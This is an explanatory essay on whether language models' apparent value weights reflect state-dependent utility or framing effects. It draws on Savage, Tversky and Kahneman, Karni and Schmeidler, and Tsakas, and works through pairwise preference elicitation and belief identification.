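# Do language models' values depend on the state of the world or on how it is described?

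## States of the world, descriptions and value weights

An agent can value the same option differently on two occasions because the world has changed, or because someone has described the same world in different words. Economists call the first case state-dependent utility, and psychologists call the second a framing effect. The distinction comes from the study of human choice, but it now matters in practice for large language models. The importance that a model seems to give to honesty or kindness, for example, can change with the prompt, and it is not obvious whether the model is responding to a different situation or only to different wording.

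Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a person who is going on a picnic with friends and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The bathing suit is worth more if the picnic is at the beach, and the racket is worth more if it is in a park away from the water.

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment and how many are still alive later, while others read how many die.

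| Of 100 patients | Alive after treatment / one year / five years | Dead after treatment / one year / five years |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 / 68 / 34 | 10 / 32 / 66 |
| Radiation | 100 / 77 / 22 | 0 / 23 / 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. They explain the effect by saying that people give more weight to cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than to raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

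In the picnic case, changing the location changed how useful a bathing suit was. The cancer study changed only the wording and kept both treatments the same. "34 out of 100 people alive" and "66 out of 100 people dead" describe the same outcome, so a patient who chose surgery would have faced the same odds whichever description they had read.

### States, acts and descriptions

Savage's theory supplies most of the vocabulary. A *state*, written $s$, is a complete way the world might be in the respects that matter to a choice, and $S$ is the set of all such states. An *outcome* $x$, from a set $X$, is anything that may happen to the person (Savage's own word is "consequence"). An *act* is an option, understood as a function $f$ that assigns an outcome $f(s)$ to every state. The picnic has two states and two acts, which makes four outcomes:

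| | Picnic at the beach | Picnic in the park |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bathing suit | a swim with friends | a bathing suit and no water |
| Buy the racket | holding a new racket while the others swim | a game of tennis |

In Savage's example, the value of owning a bathing suit depends on whether the picnic is somewhere with water. Savage argued that buying the suit is an act, and that the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim, whose rank among outcomes does not depend on where the picnic is. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out a problem with this solution. Savage's theory also requires, for every outcome, an act that yields it in every state, so some act would have to provide a refreshing swim even at a picnic without water. How finely to divide outcomes is partly the analyst's decision, and a utility that depends on the state when the outcomes are coarse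 may no longer do so when they are fine.

Nothing so far involves words. A *description* is a piece of text $d$ that picks out an act, and $[d]$ is the act it picks out. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, build a whole theory on this mapping: their agents choose between strings of symbols, and an interpretation turns each string into a function from states to outcomes. Two texts $d$ and $d'$ are *equivalent descriptions* if $[d] = [d']$, that is, if they promise the same outcome in every state. Write $V(d)$ for the value an agent puts on an option when $d$ describes it. *Description invariance* is then the requirement that

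$$\text{if } [d] = [d'], \text{ then } V(d) = V(d'),$$

and a *framing effect* is a difference in choice or valuation between equivalent descriptions.

For the cancer study, we can define a state as how long the patient would live after surgery and how long after radiation. In any given state, each treatment leads to the same length of life whichever sheet the patient has read, and both sheets give the same odds for the states. The two descriptions of surgery are therefore equivalent, as are the two of radiation, so a patient who obeys description invariance makes the same choice from either sheet.

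Tversky and Kahneman observe that this requirement is so basic that most theories assume it tacitly in how they set up the options. Savage's theory does so by treating two acts with the same outcomes in every state as one, because he sees "no point in considering them two different acts at all". His framework therefore cannot record the difference between the two sheets of paper. The proof that no utility on states and outcomes can represent a framing effect relies on this limitation.

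Equivalent descriptions can look different. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. They found that 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, while 3% gambled on the gain and took the sure loss. The popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either outcome. When the experimenters did the addition for them, people always chose the better pair.

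Two texts can also be equivalent without the reader noticing. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, equivalence depends on what the agent knows. A reader who doesn't realize that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" mean the same thing faces two different problems, and can choose differently in them without being inconsistent from her own point of view.

Something similar may have happened in the cancer study. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, noticed that the death figures are cumulative, so the 32 dead after one year include the 10 who died in treatment. They suspected that readers were adding the figures up, which gives 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients, and tested this on 180 students. With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery after reading survival figures and 22.2% after reading mortality figures. When the later mortality figures were changed to "22 more"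 and "34 more", the percentages were 73.3% and 71.1%. In a further survey, about half of the people who saw the original death figures said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4% of those who saw the rewritten ones.

So a good part of the most famous framing effect in medicine may come from people who misread the options. Macchi and Zulato call this one possible interpretation, and they also quote different percentages for the original study (75% and 58% for surgery, a smaller gap). The example still shows what a framing effect would be, since the figures on the two sheets match. But anyone who compares two wordings in an experiment, whether on people or on language models, has to ask whether the reader took them to mean the same thing.

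### Value weights

Most choices that interest people who study language models involve several values at once. A simple way to write this is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x),$$

where $v_i(x)$ is how well outcome $x$ does by value $i$, and the *value weight* $w_i$ is how much that value counts in the total.

Suppose a user asks a model whether a poem is any good, and the model can send a blunt reply or a gentle one. The blunt reply scores 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and the gentle reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If honesty has a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, the blunt reply ranks higher, with a total of 0.72 against 0.59. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6 while the replies and their scores stay the same, the gentle reply ranks higher, with 0.68 against 0.54. The totals are equal when honesty has a weight of 5/9 and kindness 4/9.

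The weight on honesty might have dropped because the user wrote the poem for a funeral tomorrow and not for a competition. That is a fact about the world, so the weight is then a function of the state, $w_i(s)$. The weight might instead have dropped because the prompt labels the blunt reply "harsh" where an earlier prompt labelled it "frank", though both prompts quote the same two replies in full, for the same user and the same occasion. If the label alone moves the weight, the weight is a function of the description, $w_i(d)$. The arithmetic is identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from a lower weight alone which has occurred.

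Doubling the scores on one value and halving its weight leaves $U$ unchanged, so a weight is meaningful only once the scale of the scores is fixed. Weights from two prompts are comparable only if the $v_i$ are the same in both.

### Why the prompt makes this hard to settle

The picnicker gets news about the world separately from descriptions of the options. When a friend phones to say that the party is going to the park, the labels in the shop don't change. Similarly, McNeil and colleagues could keep the medical figures the same and change only the wording around them.

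A language model's information about the world comes from its training and its prompt, which includes any documents or search results that software has added. The prompt also describes the options. An experimenter therefore has to change the text to change the state, and a change meant to affect only the wording may also change what the model takes the state to be.

Suppose a model gives honesty less weight when writing a Reddit post than when writing a news article. A model's *deployment context* is the task in which it makes a choice. These two contexts are different situations, because readers rely on a news article as a record, while a Reddit post may be a joke among strangers. The prompts also use different words, and the word "Reddit" may trigger a certain style of writing regardless of what the model infers about the readers. Either the situation or the wording could explain why the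 model gives honesty less weight.

The difficulty is easier to see when the pieces are in one formula. Let $p(s \mid d)$ be the probability the model gives to state $s$ after reading $d$, and let the weights depend on both the state and the wording. Then

$$V(d) = \sum_s p(s \mid d) \sum_i w_i(s, d)\, v_i\big([d](s)\big).$$

The description appears three times on the right-hand side. First, it picks out the act, $[d]$, which is the same for equivalent descriptions. Second, it can change the probabilities, $p(s \mid d)$, if the model takes the wording as evidence about its situation. This is a *belief shift*. Third, the wording may change the weights directly, with the state held fixed. An observer sees only the choices, which depend on $V(d)$, and a given change in $V(d)$ can come from the probabilities, the weights, or both.

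### How researchers fit a utility to a model's answers

The usual method is *pairwise elicitation*. The researcher describes two outcomes, asks the model which it prefers, repeats the question many times, and then moves to the next pair. Savage similarly distrusted questions about how strongly a person feels, and for his purposes thought it right to ask what the person would do in a given situation. He also saw a practical problem with asking people for a series of choices. Suppose a hot man chooses a swim over a shower and a glass of beer, and is promised the swim. His next answer can't show whether he prefers a shower to a beer, because he would now be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by asking each question in a new conversation, where the model has no record of the others.

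Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between pairs of these outcomes: a library gets a new roof (A), a park gets new benches (B), and a town hall gets new paint (C). The researcher asks about each pair 100 times, listing each outcome first in half of the trials so that any tendency to pick the first option cancels out. The model picks A over B 73 times, B over C 73 times, and A over C 88 times.

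A *Bradley–Terry model* assigns each outcome a number and assumes that the chance of choosing one outcome over another depends only on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x) - U(y))}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%, so A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0 fit all three results. Only the gaps matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would fit equally well. If the model had picked A over C only 50 times, no three numbers would have fitted, and the fitting program would have returned the closest fit, with a large error. A good fit is therefore evidence that the answers are consistent with one another, as if they came from a single scale.

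A *Thurstone model* makes similar predictions but treats the value of each outcome as a quantity that varies each time the language model is asked, following a bell curve around an average. The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. If the values of all three outcomes vary equally, the two results of 73 lead to a prediction of 89 for A over C, compared with 88 under Bradley–Terry. The Thurstone model can also let the value of each outcome vary by a different amount, which helps when a language model's answers are consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others.

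In both cases the fitted numbers strictly belong to the sentences in the prompts, because the model compared pieces of text, even though the researcher writes $U(A)$ as if the number belonged to the outcome. Suppose a second run describes outcome A as "the town repairs a leaking library", with the same building, roof and cost, and the model now picks A over B only 50 times. The gap between A and B has gone from 1 to 0. Each run may still fit its own scale very well, since a good fit within one wording doesn't constrain the model's choices under another.

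Before interpreting such a gap, the researcher needs to know the *noise floor*, the rate at which the model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated. In this example, the model went against its usual choice between A and B in 27 of 100 repeats of the same prompt. With 100 repeats per wording, a change from 73 to 70 could easily be chance, but a change from 73 to 50 almost certainly is not.

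## What a state-dependent utility can represent

If the wording of an option has no influence of its own, the value of an act $f$ depends only on how likely each state is and how good the act's outcome would be in it:

$$V(f) = \sum_s p(s)\, u(s, f(s)).$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $s$, and $u(s, x)$ is what outcome $x$ is worth to the agent if $s$ is the true state. Savage's formula has $u(f(s))$ where this one has $u(s, f(s))$, so in his theory an outcome is worth the same in every state. That is often too strict. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) gives the example of health insurance, where the value of money depends on whether the person is sick or well. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) adds two more examples: insuring things that money can't replace,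 such as heirlooms, and committing a crime for which the criminal may lose his freedom.

### The postulates that hold values constant

Savage did not start from a formula. He listed postulates about a person's preferences between acts, and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Three of them matter here:

- P2, the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, the preference between them depends only on the other states.
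- P3: if a person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, she still prefers $x$ on learning that some event has occurred, whatever the event (leaving aside events she has ruled out).
- P4: if a person would rather bet on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.

P3 and P4 are the postulates that fix the worth of outcomes across states. P3 fixes only their order. A person who prefers more money to less, whether she is sick or healthy, satisfies P3 even if an extra $1,000 matters far more to her when she is sick. P4 does most to fix how much better one outcome is than another.

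*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives an example in which P4 fails while P3 holds. A man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. In one version of the example, a sum of $q$ dollars is worth $q^2$ to his wife if he recovers and $q$ if he doesn't. Suppose she thinks he has a 30% chance of recovery. With a prize of $1, a bet on recovery is worth 0.3 to her and a bet on paralysis 0.7. With a prize of $10, the bets are worth 30 and 7. She always prefers more money to less, and her beliefs stay the same, but she prefers to bet on paralysis when the prize is $1 and on recovery when it is $10.

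Wakker and Zank drop P4 and keep the sure-thing principle, along with a complete ordering of acts and some conditions on money outcomes. What remains is

$$V(f) = \sum_s V_s(f(s)),$$

with a separate scale $V_s$ for each state. Debreu had proved this in 1960 for a finite number of states, provided that at least three of them matter to the agent, and Wakker and Zank extend it to the infinite state spaces that Savage used. Each $V_s$ is the product of a probability and a utility, $p(s)\,u(s, x)$, and their postulates give no way to separate the two factors.

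Wakker and Zank still require more money to be better in every state, so their theorem does not cover a person who prefers $x$ to $y$ in one state and $y$ to $x$ in another. Hill (2010) covers this case as well, proving that preferences over acts can have a similar additive representation without assuming P3 or P4. Karni and Schmeidler reach a similar result by assuming that each act gives the agent a lottery ticket with known odds in every state.

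### An assistant with bad news

Reversals of this sort are common when two values conflict. Suppose that an assistant has bad news for a user, and can tell the user now or wait until tomorrow. Telling scores 1 on honesty and 0 on care, and waiting scores 0 and 1. If the user is safe, honesty has a weight of 0.7 and care a weight of 0.3. If the user is at risk of self-harm, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the scores by the weights gives the worth of each outcome in each state:

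| | User is safe | User is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell now | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Let $r$ be the probability the assistant gives to the user being at risk. Then

$$V(\text{tell}) = 0.7(1 - r) + 0.3r = 0.7 - 0.4r,$$
$$V(\text{wait}) = 0.3(1 - r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r.$$

The two are equal at $r = 0.5$. Below that the assistant tells the user, and above it the assistant waits.

The four numbers in the table make up a single function $u(s, x)$, which stays fixed while the probabilities of its two columns vary. The assistant acts as if honesty had a weight of 0.7 when the user is almost certainly safe, and 0.3 when the user is almost certainly at risk. In between, the average weight on honesty is $0.7 - 0.4r$, so it changes a little with every piece of news about the user. Someone who saw only the assistant's behaviour might mistake this for unstable values. But for any given $r$,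 the assistant ranks all its acts in a single order and obeys the sure-thing principle, which is all the coherence that the additive theory requires.

If the weights were instead the same in both states, the assistant would be insensitive to risk. If honesty always had a weight of 0.6, telling would be worth 0.6 and waiting 0.4 in either state, so $r$ would not affect the choice and the assistant would break the bad news to everyone in the same way.

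A state-dependent utility also gives the assistant a reason to find out which state it is in. Suppose it can ask a question that reveals whether the user is at risk, then tell users who are not at risk and wait with those who are. Asking first is worth 0.7 in both states. At $r = 0.2$, telling straight away is worth 0.62, so the question adds 0.08. At $r = 0.5$, where the assistant doesn't know whether telling or waiting is better, the question adds 0.2. If the weights were the same in both states, the question would add nothing, because the answer could not change what the assistant does.

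Dividing the outcomes more finely, as Savage did with the bathing suit, would remove the state-dependence but leave the same four numbers. Either way, the theory can represent any change in choice that comes from a change in $r$, but not one that comes from wording alone.

### New evidence

The assistant can also learn from evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with $r = 0.25$, so that telling is worth 0.6 and waiting 0.4. The user then mentions not having slept for three days. If 80% of users at risk would say something like this, compared with 20% of safe users, $r$ rises to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.15)$, or about 0.57, and the assistant now waits.

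Wakker and Zank show that this calculation doesn't need the probabilities as a separate ingredient. It is enough to know the products $V_s$ and multiply each one by how likely the evidence is in that state:

| | Before: safe + at risk | After: safe + at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell now | 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.6 | 0.105 + 0.06 = 0.165 |
| Wait | 0.225 + 0.175 = 0.4 | 0.045 + 0.14 = 0.185 |

The totals after the evidence are smaller because nobody has rescaled them, but waiting is ahead by the same ratio as under Bayes' rule. Wakker and Zank conclude that the sure-thing principle is more central to Bayesian updating than prior probabilities are. But if an agent can choose and learn using the products alone, its choices may never show what the separate factors are.

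### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

Take any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive in the same states as $p(s)$. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\, u(s, f(s)) = \sum_s q(s) \left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\, u(s, f(s))\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is another state-dependent utility. Together with $q$, it gives every act the same value as $p$ and $u$ did, so it predicts the same choices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, used this point to argue against the idea that a person's bets reveal her probabilities. Drèze had raised the problem in 1961.

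Assistant A is the one from the example, with $r = 0.25$. The substitution turns it into assistant B, which assigns probability 0.5 to the user being at risk and has A's utilities multiplied by $p/q$. This ratio is 1.5 if the user is safe and 0.5 if the user is at risk.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the user is at risk | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tell / wait, user is safe | 0.7 / 0.3 | 1.05 / 0.45 |
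| Tell / wait, user is at risk | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.15 / 0.35 |
| Total for telling | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total for waiting | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A and B would make the same choice between any two acts, both before and after the remark about sleep. But B assigns the danger twice the probability that A does, and its utilities give less weight to what happens if the danger is real. This difference in utilities would matter a great deal to anyone deciding which of them to deploy.

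The weights in A's utility add up to 1 in both states, while those in B's add up to 1.5 in one state and 0.5 in the other. This is no reason to reject B, because the rule that weights add up to 1 in every state is a convention about scales, and no choice between acts supports it. The rule assumes that equal amounts of honesty and care are worth the same in total whether or not the user is in danger.

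The substitution leaves the agent's beliefs almost entirely open, but within each state that matters to her it preserves the order of outcomes and the relative sizes of the differences between them. For example, if the user is at risk, care counts 7/3 times as much as honesty for both assistants. Choices therefore reveal a good deal about what an agent wants in a given state, and much less about how likely she thinks the state is. Baccelli (2021) draws attention to this asymmetry in *Expected Utility in 3D*. The same problem arises when a researcher tries to infer from a language model's answers what the model takes its situation to be.

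Baccelli also shows that the problem is slightly worse than the condition on $q$ suggests. An agent who gives a state no probability makes the same choices as one who thinks it possible but doesn't care what happens in it. So $q$ can be positive even where $p$ is zero, as long as every outcome has the same value there. If our assistant is indifferent between telling and waiting when the user has already closed the window, we can't infer from its choices between the two how likely it thinks a closed window is.

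### Dollars and yen

This problem can arise even for a person who satisfies all of Savage's postulates, so it doesn't come from allowing state-dependent utilities. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show this with an example that uses two currencies. A dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen, depending on which of three states occurs. A person is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 in a different state and nothing in the other two. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the three states equally likely.

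Now let the tickets pay in yen. One yen buys a hundredth of a dollar in the first state and only a 150th in the third, so she would rather have a yen in the first. She is indifferent only if the tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. An observer who takes the yen as the constant measure of value will infer probabilities in proportion to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150:

| Yen to the dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
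|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the dollar has constant value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability if the yen has constant value | 0.4054 | 0.3243 | 0.2703 |

The woman's preferences are the same in both rows, and they satisfy P3 and P4 whichever currency the observer uses. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability within either currency, but it doesn't determine which currency to use, because the claim that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state isn't a claim about her preferences between acts. One odd consequence, Baccelli notes, is that an observer could attribute the same probabilities to everyone who obeys Savage's postulates and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities.

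The error can be large. In the main version of Tsakas's example, the wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her indifference implies that she gives recovery a probability of 90%. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, because she can spend it with him, the implied probability is about 82%. If it is worth nine times as much, the implied probability is 50%.

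Savage called the problem "serious" in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, but said he was "willing to live with it" until something better came along. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some theorists don't regard it as a problem, since every version of the probabilities predicts the same choices. He replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for another purpose. An investor who consults an expert on house prices wants to know what the expert expects, not whether the expert will buy a house.

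### Further data that can identify beliefs

Karni and Schmeidler's remedy is to ask about a second kind of option, which they call a *prize-state lottery*. Suppose a football fan is deciding whether to watch a match in the stadium or on television, and it may rain. With an ordinary act, she has to judge the chance of rain herself, but with a prize-state lottery she is given the probabilities, such as a 15% chance of sitting in the stadium in the rain and an 85% chance of sitting there in good weather. Her preferences between such lotteries therefore depend on $u(s, x)$ alone.

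A consistency condition links the two sets of preferences. Roughly, if two options differ in only one state, the fan must rank them the same way as acts and as lotteries. Her choices between acts reveal the products $p(s)\,u(s, x)$, her choices between lotteries reveal $u(s, x)$, and dividing the first by the second gives $p(s)$.

For both assistants, A and B, choices between acts show a probability-weighted utility gap of 0.3 in favor of telling if the user is safe and 0.1 in favor of waiting if the user is at risk. Choices between lotteries show the gaps without the probabilities. A's are 0.4 and 0.4, so dividing gives a probability of 0.75 that the user is safe and 0.25 that the user is at risk. B's are 0.6 and 0.2, so both probabilities are 0.5. Asking whether it is better to tell users or to wait when half of those in this position are at risk is enough to distinguish the two assistants.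 A is indifferent, and B prefers to tell them.

The theory's weak point is that some choices between prize-state lotteries are hard to imagine. It requires the fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with watching at home while the sun shines, and nobody can offer her that choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit the difficulty but point out that people do sometimes choose between different odds on the same states. For example, a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the odds on how long he will live.

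*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) makes a related proposal that uses the agent's preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities. It requires less than the method with prize-state lotteries, which guarantees a unique answer. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) shows that the 1983 proposal doesn't guarantee one, because the choice of hypothetical probabilities is arbitrary.

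Tsakas looks for a solution using ordinary bets. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he got the drug or the placebo, so a dollar is worth the same to her either way. Bets on the placebo that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her true probabilities, as do bets that count only if he doesn't. Tsakas calls the drug-or-placebo question a *proxy*.

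To see how this leads back to the man's recovery, suppose that her bets give the placebo a probability of 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. She knows that its overall probability is 50%, so her probability of recovery, $R$, must satisfy

$$0.25R + 0.5625(1 - R) = 0.5,$$

which gives $R = 0.2$. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, and since a placebo does nothing, that is also the probability she gave to his recovery before anyone mentioned a trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug useless, because the two conditional probabilities are then equal and $R$ could be anything.

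A proxy doesn't have to affect the illness. In another of Tsakas's examples, a doctor predicts that the man will recover, and the wife learns that the doctor has a 50% chance of being a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She has no stake in the doctor's competence once she knows how her husband is. A similar proxy might work for the assistant, such as whether a warning about the user comes from a reliable screening test or a random number generator.

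For some purposes it is enough to know whether a reported belief is too high or too low. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas 2021) considers a Democrat who states a probability that her candidate will win, knowing that her chance of a prize depends on her accuracy. The experimenter then offers her a choice of two coin tosses. The first pays both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign on heads, and neither on tails. The second pays the prize on heads and the donation on tails. If she chooses the first, her stated probability was too high, and if she chooses the second, it was too low. If she is indifferent, she reported her real belief.

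None of these methods works from choices between the original acts alone. Tsakas compares his proxies to the instrumental variables that economists use, because they replace an implausible assumption with a more plausible one. Instead of assuming that the wife values money equally whether or not her husband recovers, he assumes that she doesn't care whether her husband took the drug once she knows how he is. Her bets can't confirm this second assumption. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

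## Why a state-dependent utility cannot represent a framing effect

A short proof shows that no pair of $p$ and $u$ fits a framing effect, even though many pairs fit the same choices and $u$ can reverse the order of two outcomes from one state to the next.

Let $d$ and $d'$ be equivalent descriptions of act $f$, and let $e$ and $e'$ be equivalent descriptions of act $g$. An agent who reads $d$ and $e$ strictly prefers $d$. When she reads $d'$ and $e'$, she strictly prefers $e'$. Now try to represent both preferences with a state-dependent utility:

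1. Replace each text with the act it picks out: $[d] = [d'] = f$ and $[e] = [e'] = g$.
2. She prefers $d$ to $e$, so $\sum_s p(s)\,u(s, f(s)) > \sum_s p(s)\,u(s, g(s))$, or $V(f) > V(g)$.
3. She prefers $e'$ to $d'$, so $V(g) > V(f)$.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Choosing a different $p$ or $u$ can't fix this, because both enter at step 2, after the descriptions have been dropped. The argument also works with a single option. If the agent would pay $30 for it under one description and $20 under an equivalent one, $V(f)$ would have to equal two different numbers.

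The same contradiction follows if $V$ is any function of acts, not only a sum of probabilities times utilities, because any such function gives $f$ a single value. For example, $V$ could rank each act by its worst outcome or give small probabilities extra weight. In some theories, an act has no value of its own because its appeal depends on what the agent would regret having passed up. But these theories still treat preference as a relation between acts, and no one can strictly prefer $f$ to $g$ and also $g$ to $f$.

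Tversky and Kahneman say an agent could avoid framing effects by converting every formulation of a problem into one standard form before evaluating it. Step 1 of the proof is this conversion. Tversky and Kahneman point out that listeners do this with ordinary sentences, quickly recoding them into a form that no longer distinguishes the active voice from the passive. People don't reliably do the same with options.

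### Two prompts about the same risk

For the assistant with bad news, telling the user now is worth 0.62 at $r = 0.2$, and waiting is worth 0.38. Suppose the assistant waits when the prompt contains "a 20% chance that the user is at risk" but tells the user when it contains "an 80% chance that the user is safe".

Let $a$ be the utility of telling the user minus the utility of waiting if the user is safe, and let $b$ be the same difference if the user is at risk. The assistant should tell the user if $0.8a + 0.2b$ is positive and wait if it is negative. With the original weights, $a = 0.4$ and $b = -0.4$, so the sum is 0.24. To explain both choices, the sum would have to be negative after the first prompt and positive after the second. Since the sum is the same after both prompts, no values of $a$ and $b$ can explain both choices.

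Either choice is easy to explain alone. The original honesty weights, 0.7 for a safe user and 0.3 for a user at risk, explain why the assistant tells. Weights of 0.55 and 0.1 explain why it waits, because they make the sum $0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = -0.08$. A researcher who fitted each prompt separately would fit both choices perfectly and might mistakenly report that the assistant's weights depend on its situation. State-dependent weights can vary only with the user's condition, and both prompts give the same odds that the user is at risk.

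### Choices made with some probability

A single reversal may reflect nothing more than the noise floor. Suppose the assistant draws one of three utilities at random each time it has to choose:

| How often drawn | Weight on honesty (safe / at risk) | Telling / waiting at $r = 0.2$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.62 / 0.38 | tell |
| 30% | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.36 / 0.64 | wait |
| 20% | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.90 / 0.10 | tell |

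This assistant tells the user 70% of the time after either prompt, because each of the three utilities leads to the same choice under both prompts.

The same holds for any fixed probability distribution $\mu$ over functions $W$ that assign a value to each act. As long as the agent breaks ties in the same way under both wordings,

$$P(d \text{ over } e) = \mu\big(W(f) > W(g)\big) = P(d' \text{ over } e').$$

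Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this equation if they assign scores to acts rather than to the sentences describing them. Randomness alone can therefore change an agent's answer when the same prompt is repeated, but it can't make an answer more likely under one of two equivalent descriptions than under the other.

A gap between the choice rates that is too large for chance is a framing effect even if the majority choice stays the same, as when telling falls from 90% to 60%. One could still describe the gap as random choice by letting the words "at risk" make the second row of the table more likely, but then $\mu$ depends on the wording, which is itself a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman call departures from rational choice "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and a gap must meet that standard to count as a framing effect.

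### What a difference between groups shows

Most studies of framing in people give each version of a problem to a different group. Machina's *Choice Under Uncertainty* recounts the best-known case, from 1981, in which respondents chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

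No respondent answered both versions, so the study didn't show any individual's preference reversing between descriptions, which the proof for a single agent requires. The probabilistic version doesn't require such a reversal, because picking a respondent at random is like drawing a utility from $\mu$. If the experimenters assign people to groups at random and everyone obeys description invariance, about the same share of each group should choose the first program. The actual shares were 72% and 22%, which are far too different to fit that prediction.

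If we assume that each respondent has a settled answer to each version, we can work out roughly how many people the wording affected. At most 22% would choose the first program both times, and possibly nobody would, so between 50% and 94% would answer the two versions differently. The exact figure depends on how many people would choose the first program only when they read about deaths. If nobody would, then 50% switch, 22% always choose the first program and 28% always choose the second. Goldin and Reck show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that plausible restrictions on behavior can at least partly identify the preferences of people who choose consistently across frames.

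The respondents may not have settled answers, though. Each might choose the first program with a probability of 72% under one wording and 22% under the other, and the group totals would look the same. A researcher studying a language model can give it both versions hundreds of times in separate conversations, which lets her measure one agent's choice rates directly instead of inferring them from a group.

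### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the descriptions really are equivalent. In *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, Jullien uses the psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between *strict* framing, which redescribes exactly the same situation, and *loose* framing, where two situations are equivalent only from the perspective of economic theory. He counts the disease problem as strict framing.

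In one example of loose framing, one group imagines having received 1,000 Israeli pounds and chooses between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Another group imagines having received 2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups can end up with 1,500 pounds for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Machina reports that 84% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 31% of the second. The proof applies here only if the outcome is just the final sum. If losing 500 pounds is part of the outcome, the two sure options are different acts, and a utility can give them different values.

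Another case of loose framing has the advantage that each person sees both versions at once. Payne and Braunstein showed people pairs of gambles in which they would spin two wheels, one that could win them 40 cents and one that could lose them 40 cents:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first wheel wins | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the second wheel loses | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overall chance of gaining 40 cents | 0.3 | 0.3 |
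| Overall chance of losing 40 cents | 0.2 | 0.2 |

According to Machina, people tended to choose A, though they should be indifferent whatever their attitude to risk. The gambles have the same odds but give different outcomes for some positions of the pointers, so they are equivalent only for someone who doesn't care where a pointer stops.

The two prompts about the user also need to be checked for equivalence. They are equivalent if every user is either safe or at risk. But if the assistant takes "safe" to mean that the news won't upset the user at all, the second prompt leaves a 20% chance of anything from mild distress to self-harm, which is better than a 20% chance of self-harm. For cases where an analyst treats two statements as equivalent and the agent doesn't, Blume and colleagues suggest measuring the degree of framing bias, from the analyst's point of view, as the probability the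 agent gives to exactly one of the statements being true.

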